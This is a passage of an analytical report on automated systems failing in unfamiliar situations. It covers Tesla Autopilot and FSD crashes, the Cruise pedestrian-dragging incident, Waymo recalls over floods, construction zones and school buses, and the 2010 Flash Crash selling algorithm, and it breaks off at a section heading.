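An automatic system that reacted only once the truck entered the car's lane would have had much less time. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. If that point was about 14 metres from the front of the truck, as the point of impact was at Williston, the truck had been crossing the car's path for a little under three seconds. Stopping from 69 mph at 7 m/s² takes 68 metres, which the car covered in 2.2 seconds. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time, and even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

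### Why the trailers did not register

The Model S in the Williston crash had a forward-facing camera and a radar, and its emergency braking required both to agree. The camera system used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified vehicles with the help of a large set of images of their rears. That suits a system meant to keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but NHTSA explained that the side of a trailer was not a valid target in that set.

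With cruise control on, the design allowed the car to brake for an object in its path that the camera could not classify, but only if the radar detected it too. The trailer did not trigger this braking either.

The radar was set up to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was moving across the road. This kind of radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. A trailer crossing at a right angle moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it does with a bridge, a parked car or a sign above the road.

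Car radars of that period also measured height poorly, so a sign over the road could resemble an obstacle on it. Engineers commonly ignored echoes from stationary objects, or gave them little weight, to keep cars from braking for every overhead sign. Such a filter can easily discard the echo from a high trailer with open space underneath. At Williston the car's bonnet passed under the trailer with little more than scrapes.

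The claim that the filter discarded the trailer's echo is an inference. NHTSA found that the software was designed to avoid braking for false alarms and that the trailer's movement did not match what the radar was designed to detect. Neither agency published radar data from the crash or described how the car treated overhead signs.

A later statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gives the inference some support. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) recalls that four months after the Williston crash, Musk said when presenting a new version of Autopilot's software that its improved use of radar would likely have detected the trailer. If new software was enough, the radar was probably receiving a usable echo and the old software was discarding it. But Musk was defending his company's product, and his statement is not a test result.

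Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in one situation out of 1,000, both will do so together in only one out of a million. But a miss by either sensor prevents braking. At Williston the misses were not independent, because Tesla had set up both sensors to detect a vehicle ahead, seen from behind and moving in the same direction as the car.

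The value of a clear reading therefore depends on the type of hazard. Suppose one situation in 100 has a hazard ahead. If a detector misses 1% of such hazards, a clear reading lowers the chance of a hazard to about one in 10,000. If it misses all of them, the chance stays at one in 100. Autopilot's clear reading was good evidence that there was no slower car in the lane but very weak evidence that no truck was crossing it.

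Other manufacturers had the same limitation. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. An industry research project had reported in 2011 that systems recognized such targets very late or not at all, and that it was hard to make them brake for these targets without causing too many false alarms.

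Less is public about the detection failure at Delray Beach. Tesla told the NTSB that its camera software had detected and tracked the truck only intermittently, Insurance Journal reported. The software may have detected the truck at times, much as Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg without classifying her consistently. If so, this car had a stronger signal than the one at Williston. NHTSA's explanation about images of vehicle rears covered cars from 2014 to 2016 and may not apply to the 2018 Model 3.

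### The signals that remained

Both cars had three kinds of information that did not depend on recognizing a trailer correctly.

| Signal | Williston | Delray Beach | Where the system lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer in the camera image | Very probably visible, but investigators recovered no images of the crash | Visible in the car's own video | Detection and classification, so planning had no obstacle to avoid |
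| Road with cross traffic | Side roads, businesses and driveways | About 34 intersections and driveways in five miles | The software did not use road type to prevent activation |
| No hands on the wheel | 25 seconds of contact in 37 minutes | None for the last 7.7 seconds | At Williston it led only to warnings, which a touch reset; at Delray Beach the time was too short for a warning |

The type of road was the most useful of these because the system could have acted on it before any truck appeared. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) gives the count of intersections and driveways at Delray Beach. Near Williston, police had recorded 84 crashes in five years on a ten-mile stretch of highway centred on the intersection where Brown died.

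The Model S used satellite positioning, commercial map data and speed signs read by its camera to determine the type of road and the speed limit. On the undivided road that Brown took first, the software capped his speed at 5 mph above the limit. Highway 27A had a central median, so the software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. A median separates opposing traffic but does not stop trucks from turning across the road. The software therefore allowed higher speeds on a road with crossing traffic, which the car's sensors could not handle.

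This also bears on whether Brown misused the system, since misuse would put the case outside the definition used here. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was intended for roads where ramps limit access, and Highway 27A was not one. But Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, which fits Highway 27A well. A driver could reasonably have thought the road was suitable, because the car's software treated it as preferred. The manual was clearer that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, yet the car gave its first warning only after one to five minutes at highway speed.

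At Williston, the driver's hands were off the wheel, a strong sign that he might not be ready to take over. Autopilot would slow the car only if he ignored the whole series of warnings, and he could restart the series by touching the wheel. The NTSB also found that steering force is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

At Delray Beach the signal was much weaker. Drivers often take their hands off the wheel for eight seconds without incident, and Tesla said this was too short to trigger a warning. A European rule due to take effect in 2018 required a first warning only after 15 seconds. A camera watching Banner's eyes might have responded sooner, but nobody has published evidence of where he was looking.

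Blocking Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have prevented its use in both crashes. The drivers might still not have watched the road, but they would have had to steer for themselves, which makes it harder to stop paying attention for long.

### Whether the driver was a sufficient safeguard

Tesla maintained that Autopilot assists a driver who must pay attention at all times. After the Delray Beach crash, the company said that drivers who use it properly are safer than those without assistance, the Associated Press reported. On this view, the system relied on the driver to respond to crossing trucks.

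In 2017 NHTSA found no defect and judged that Tesla had considered distraction and other misuse when it designed the system. It also calculated that the rate of crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, though the figure covers all miles driven, including those with Autopilot off. But its report also described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable" and held manufacturers responsible for designing for inattentive drivers.

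The NTSB replied that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This was technically possible, since Tesla's cars could already determine the type of road. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, told the Associated Press that General Motors' Super Cruise worked only on divided highways without turn lanes in the median.

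After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to impose such a limit as a contributing cause. It also blamed NHTSA for having no way to check that manufacturers had adequate safeguards. In both crashes the truck driver had failed to give way, and the NTSB included this in the probable cause along with the car driver's inattention.

The NTSB has the better argument. Tesla knew that its system could not handle crossing traffic, but on roads where such traffic was common, it relied on drivers to pay attention and measured their attention poorly. That safeguard would predictably fail when a driver was inattentive. Boeing had similarly relied on pilots to deal with the false landing mode on flight 1951.

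### What Tesla changed before the second crash

Tesla released version 8 of its software in September 2016. On preferred roads at more than 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. A driver who triggered three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart. The new version also relied more on radar to detect objects.

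The new warnings addressed long periods of hands-free driving over a whole trip, like Brown's. They could not have helped Banner, whose hands were off the wheel for less than eight seconds. Tesla also made the timing of the warnings depend on road type, but drivers could still switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

The radar change was more relevant to Delray Beach. Musk had said that with it, the car would probably have detected the Williston trailer, yet less than three years later a newer Tesla did not brake for a very similar one. Tesla told the NTSB that the Model 3's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Better detection would have made little difference if the braking function still excluded this type of crash. The public accounts do not include what the Model 3's radar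 recorded, so it is unclear whether detection had improved.

### Parked emergency vehicles and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021 because Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier incidents. The agency initially listed 11 such crashes since January 2018. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

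A parked fire engine, like a crossing trailer, comes closer at the car's own speed, so a radar filter for stationary objects could discard it. But people had also marked these scenes to tell drivers that the road ahead was not normal. By 2022 the agency had analysed 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In most of the 16 crashes, the car detected the obstacle and gave a collision warning, but only immediately before impact, too late to be of much use.

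The investigation grew to cover roughly 1,000 crashes of many types. It found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars, including every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

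Teslarati reported that the recall's software update added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, used it outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would lose access to Autosteer. The NTSB had asked for a limit on use, but the recall instead added checks, some of which depended on road type. It addressed the driver's attention, not the detection of parked or crossing vehicles.

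In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reported that the agency knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update.

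It is hard to judge the update from the number of those crashes without knowing the miles driven and the crash rate before the update. The test result is more direct evidence of a weakness, though it applies only when the camera cannot see the driver. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so incomplete installation is not the problem. The recall query appears to still be open in late 2026.

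### Later software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers on city streets. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

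Such a system has to distinguish an image of an empty road from one too poor to show whether the road is empty. The altimeters on flight 1951 had a "non computed data" label for a similar purpose. Without a reliable label of this kind, the rest of the software can treat a road where glare hides a car as an empty road.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

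Relying on a human supervisor has a further weakness here, because a driver who can see through the glare may not realize that the cameras cannot. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented it from identifying them consistently. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

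In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the last stage before the agency closes the case or seeks a recall. In a letter of 2 July, it demanded records about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) linked the request to the decision to remove radar. Tesla had until 12 August to respond, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. 快科技 also reported that the agency was examining a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

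Radar works through glare, fog and dust, so it could have detected a vehicle that the camera missed. Whether it would have prevented these crashes depends on how the software combined the two sensors. The 2015 Model S required both to agree before emergency braking, so a blinded camera could still have blocked it.

The visibility investigation appears to still be open as of late 2026. On the day it sent the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unneeded braking by Teslas. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in the United States. Federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged in each crash, but redactions limit what the public can learn about the causes.

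## Robotaxis that noticed a hazard and carried on

In the two Florida crashes, Tesla's software did not identify anything as an obstacle to avoid. Robotaxis have also failed at a later stage, after their software registered that something was wrong. In 2023 a Cruise car detected that it had hit something and stopped, then drove on with a woman underneath it. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo cars slowed for floodwater without stopping, entered closed freeway lanes, and moved off while school buses were still signalling them to wait. In most of these cases the software detected and classified the hazard, but its response was too weak or another goal outweighed the hazard.

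### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver left a traffic light at Market and 5th Streets side by side. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for a twentieth of a second, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

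The fullest account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and the public version of Exponent's analysis has large redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two documents' timelines and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The table counts seconds from the robotaxi's impact with the woman.

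| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision | None |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed of about 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Software begins to lose track of her | Speeds up slightly soon afterwards |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | None for half a second |
| −0.25 | Software detects occupied space ahead | Commands braking and steers right |
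| 0 | Front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | Rejects this position as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off | Begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | Mismatch between the wheels' rotation has built up | Begins to stop |
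| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops for good | Stays in place |

The first sign of danger came almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, when the robotaxi's software predicted conflicting paths for the two of them. But the software only checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, so the danger in the next lane didn't affect the robotaxi's speed.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the robotaxi had no time to detect her there first. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have left about two seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Its judgement that a human driver would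 probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others. In its recall report, Cruise explained that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In this crash the software reached its choice in four steps:

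1. It treated the object as a possible person. It had no stable classification for the woman, but after a collision it applied the same rules to every object that was not a large one such as a vehicle.
2. To locate the impact, it used the object's last tracked position. The woman was by then so close to the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact.
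3. For a side impact, it selected an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over. For a frontal impact, it would have selected an emergency stop.
4. It checked whether the car was already in a suitable place. The car was in the outermost lane, but the software's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so it rejected the position and drove on.

The first step was an improvement on the software in the Uber car in Tempe, which assumed that an unidentified object was stationary. But it did not protect the woman, because the rules allowed the car to move after a side impact even if it might have hit a person.

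Pulling over makes sense after the kind of crash the rule seems to assume, though the redactions cover much of Cruise's reasoning. If a cyclist scrapes along a car's door and falls, the cyclist ends up beside the car, and leaving the traffic lane lowers the risk of a second collision. But if a person is under the car, almost any movement makes the injuries worse. Engineers call the intended result of pulling over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman pointed out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest option.

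Cruise had given its software a suitable response, the emergency stop, but the software could select it only if it located the impact correctly. Neither the software nor the autothrottle on flight 1951 had a suitable response to a wrong diagnosis, even when other data contradicted that diagnosis.

### Signals after the impact

Plenty of data contradicted the diagnosis of a side impact. One front wheel had just run over something with enough force to activate the anti-lock brakes. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The software had tracked her for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, then lost track of her a few feet away, just before the car struck an unidentified object. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes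 this as the software in essence forgetting her.

Her body held the car back and one wheel slipped. The car finally stopped because the mismatch between its wheels became large enough for the software to treat it as a malfunction. Cruise had programmed its cars to stop when they could no longer drive reliably. Without that rule, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to pull over. The software thus had a cautious response to uncertainty about the car's own condition, but none to uncertainty about the location of the person it had hit.

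Cruise's remote assistance staff could have resolved those doubts. They connected to the car from Arizona within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for these operators before moving. Waiting would probably have spared her the dragging, but it would not have been a perfect safeguard. The remote staff classed the accident as a "minor collision", and a Cruise manager later planned to tell regulators that the car was designed to pull over after one.

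A brief wait would have blocked a lane but given the operators enough time to connect. San Francisco had repeatedly criticised Cruise for stranded cars that held up traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggested that this pressure may have influenced the design. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" the next day, and the company kept its fleet on the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one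 such collision by then was about 5% to 40%, so the crash is consistent with the estimate but fits the 10-million-mile end better.

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt.

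Waymo wrote in its recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water". The planning software evidently received this information, because the car slowed. The defect was that on faster roads the cars "may slow but not stop".

Slowing was the wrong kind of caution for deep water, although it arguably made the car's response more than purely routine. Slowing helps with hazards that are less dangerous at low speed, such as a pothole or loose gravel. Entering deep water slowly does not make it shallower, and a current can still carry the car away.

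Slowing can also give a system time to assess a hazard better and then stop. A car braking moderately, at 3 m/s², needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. Waymo has not published the car's speed or how far away it detected the water. If the car had slowed well before the water's edge, it could have stopped in little extra distance, and stopping would very probably have saved it.

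Waymo left the cause-of-defect box blank, so it is unclear why its cars did not stop. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and most water on roads is shallow enough to cross. Stopping too readily is also a problem. According to Traffic Technology Today, a Waymo car stalled at water in Austin in early May while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty.

Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area, and the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Earlier in April, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the same city. Water across a road is more likely to be deep during a flash flood than after an ordinary shower, so the car should have treated the same sensor reading as a stronger sign of danger.

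It is less certain that these warnings were signals of novelty, because that depends on whether the system had them. The car may not have received them. But Waymo also controls when and where its fleet drives, and it probably already had some weather limits, since it described those it introduced after the incident as additional. Waymo has not explained how it used the flood warnings that day.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

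That same April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled the software over both sets of incidents, but its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives different causes for them.

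In Phoenix, the software did not recognize explicit closure signs. This failure occurred at the same stage as the Teslas' failure to detect the trailers. The six cars therefore carried on without registering the hazard, and better planning would not have helped because the planning stage had no information about the closure.

Waymo wrote that in the Bay Area incidents, the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first is a planning error. A car may detect the cones and still drive between them because its software gives more weight to avoiding, say, a fast vehicle in the next lane. Waymo did not name the other hazards or state how many of the seven cars made each error. News coverage tended to simplify this. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*,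 for instance, attributed the incidents in both states to the cars failing to recognize the construction zones.

One passenger's account fits the planning error. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo along Highway 101 in May when it reached a construction zone with signs, lights and cones. Slade recalled in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the zone and took an exit.

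The car's attempts to merge suggest that its software had registered a reason to leave the lane but could not find a gap. If so, it needed an option other than forcing its way into traffic or driving through the cones, such as stopping before the cones and asking for remote help. But a passenger cannot see what the software has identified, and the car may have been trying to change lanes for another reason.

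Speeding up was a separate error. Waymo's description of the defect covers both entering a construction zone and driving "at speed" inside it. A closed lane has little or no ordinary traffic, so software that has not recognized the closure may treat it as a clear road. By then, Slade's car had several signs that the road was not clear, including the cones it had just passed and a police car behind it.

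Slowing down would have reduced the danger to anyone working in the closed lanes. Stopping on a freeway is normally risky because of the traffic behind, but the risk is lower in a closed lane, where most traffic is construction vehicles. The filing mentions no injuries, and Waymo did not give the cars' speeds.

The Phoenix construction was planned in advance, so information about the closures also existed before the cars set out. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns that agencies feed data about roadworks into exchanges that connect to vehicles. It is not publicly known whether Waymo had such data for these sites. If it did, the system could have kept the cars off those ramps without reading any signs.

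After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents followed within a month. The measures either did not cover lanes closed with cones or did not work well enough there, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

### Robotaxis that moved off beside school buses

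A school bus in the United States flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when children are getting on or off. Other drivers must generally stop and wait, because the bus can hide a child who is about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses drove on while these signals were still active.

The best-documented case happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo robotaxi approached the bus from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

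Waymo explained the error in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was supposed to keep the car still for a school bus with flashing lights and also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two rules had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved out of the way.

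A bus that is letting children off with its stop arm out is not about to pull away. The car was stopping for the lights or the stop arm, so the software had already detected evidence against its prediction about the bus, but it acted on the prediction anyway. Staying still would have prevented these violations and would have caused only a short delay if the bus did need the space. The choice is harder if the car is blocking a different vehicle, such as a fire engine, but even then moving past the bus could endanger a child.

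One could argue that this case does not belong here, because Waymo had foreseen stopped school buses and provided the right response, which the cars had begun to carry out. On this view, a new release broke something that had worked before, and better testing should have caught it.

The case still meets the definition if the situation includes the software's state as well as the scene on the road. Waymo had foreseen a stopped school bus but had not provided a suitable response for one that its software also predicted would move. As on flight 1951, the system had other information, in this case the bus's lights and stop arm, that contradicted its internal error. The case is a weaker example of novelty than the flood because the street scene was familiar and the designers had created the conflict.

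Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and pointed out that the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past the buses. Those sensors offer some protection, but they cannot detect a child completely hidden behind a bus. A spokesperson also told CBS News that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). That figure covers all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence of safety around school buses.

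The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and 20 November. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from Austin ISD's lawyers, states that five of these came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road.

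The correction did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. The conflict between the two rules may not explain every pass either. Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to it, fewer than the passes in Austin alone, although not every pass leads to a citation. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how its cars and remote staff decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. If remote staff approved any of the passes, the error was not only in the car's software.

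### The remedies Waymo filed

For the flood recall, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. For school buses it changed the software, and for construction zones it did both.

| Recall | Vehicles | Limits on driving | Software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 3,791 | From 20 April 2026, Waymo avoided times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads | Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed in May |
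| Construction zones | 3,871 | Waymo restricted freeway driving from 19 May 2026 and began to resume it on 25 June | Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo improved recognition, changed priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in a zone |
| School buses | 3,067 | None in the filing | Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo gave staying still for the bus priority over clearing the way |

Waymo introduced the flood limits on the day of the incident, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It could act this quickly because the limits did not require the cars to judge the depth of water any better. But a car that met deep water outside the restricted times and places could still slow down and drive in. Flash floods develop quickly, so the protection depends on how well Waymo predicts them and how large a safety margin it allows. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA treated the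 limits as an interim remedy and reminded Waymo to submit a description of the final one.

A software change can correct the behaviour wherever the car meets the hazard. With school buses, the cars had already detected the signals and begun to respond, so the main correction was to settle which of the two rules took priority. But Waymo began installing the correction more than six weeks after its first known case on 22 September. Software changes can also introduce new errors, as the August 2025 release had done.

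Waymo could have limited driving in the meantime. On 20 November the Austin district demanded that it keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. CBS News quoted a complaint that the company "refused to cease operations" during those hours. The restriction would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, including the commuting peaks, but it would have worked immediately, whether or not Waymo had diagnosed the fault correctly. Waymo had already installed its correction in every car by 20 November, so the case for a restriction was stronger in October, when its engineers had identified the problem but had not yet released a fix.

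The construction-zone remedy is the most complete of the three because it addresses several points where the system could fail to detect or act on a hazard. Better recognition addresses the Phoenix error, and the new priorities address the Bay Area planning error. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles that may be in a construction zone, and expanded what remote staff can do if a car enters one. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the company has since issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, days after California barred its cars from freeways. The school-bus correction is also in doubt. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began to question the recall's effectiveness in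 November, and that the NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

The new rule to slow down in a possible construction zone lets the car act before it is certain that it is in one. Uber's software did not act on its uncertainty in this way when its classification of Elaine Herzberg kept changing. Slowing was not enough in the San Antonio flood, but it suits a construction zone better, because a slower car is less dangerous to workers and gives remote staff more time to step in.

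## The 2010 Flash Crash: a selling program that misread trading volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. US regulators found that a computer program executing a very large sell order had played a central part in this Flash Crash. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, which it measured correctly, but heavy trading no longer meant that there were plenty of buyers. This fault differs from that of most of the robotaxis described above, which detected a hazard but responded too weakly.

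### Futures, liquidity and market makers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The program was selling E-mini S&P 500 futures, which track an index of 500 large US companies and pay out in cash. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. In May 2010 one contract represented a little over $50,000 of shares. The contracts traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

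A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. This requires enough buy and sell orders waiting near the current price. Market makers supply many of these orders by offering to buy and sell at the same time. They earn the small difference between the two prices and avoid holding much for long. High-frequency traders often do something similar with very fast computers. These traders keep the contracts they buy only briefly, so someone else must eventually want to hold them.

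### The order and the rule that set its pace

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report at length. The seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its existing shareholdings. The regulators did not name it, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

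The company's order was to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Times in the table are local to New York.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Buy orders waiting in the E-mini are worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
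| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%; high-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to about $58 million; the exchange halts E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

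On most days this is a sensible way to sell. Selling a fixed share of volume keeps a large order from dominating the market, since the program slows down when few people are trading. Heavy trading normally means that many people are willing to buy. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, defended the rule as a way of adapting to the market's liquidity.

The same company had handled an earlier order of similar size or larger more cautiously, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that order took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, or roughly 3,750 a minute.

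### How more trading led to more selling

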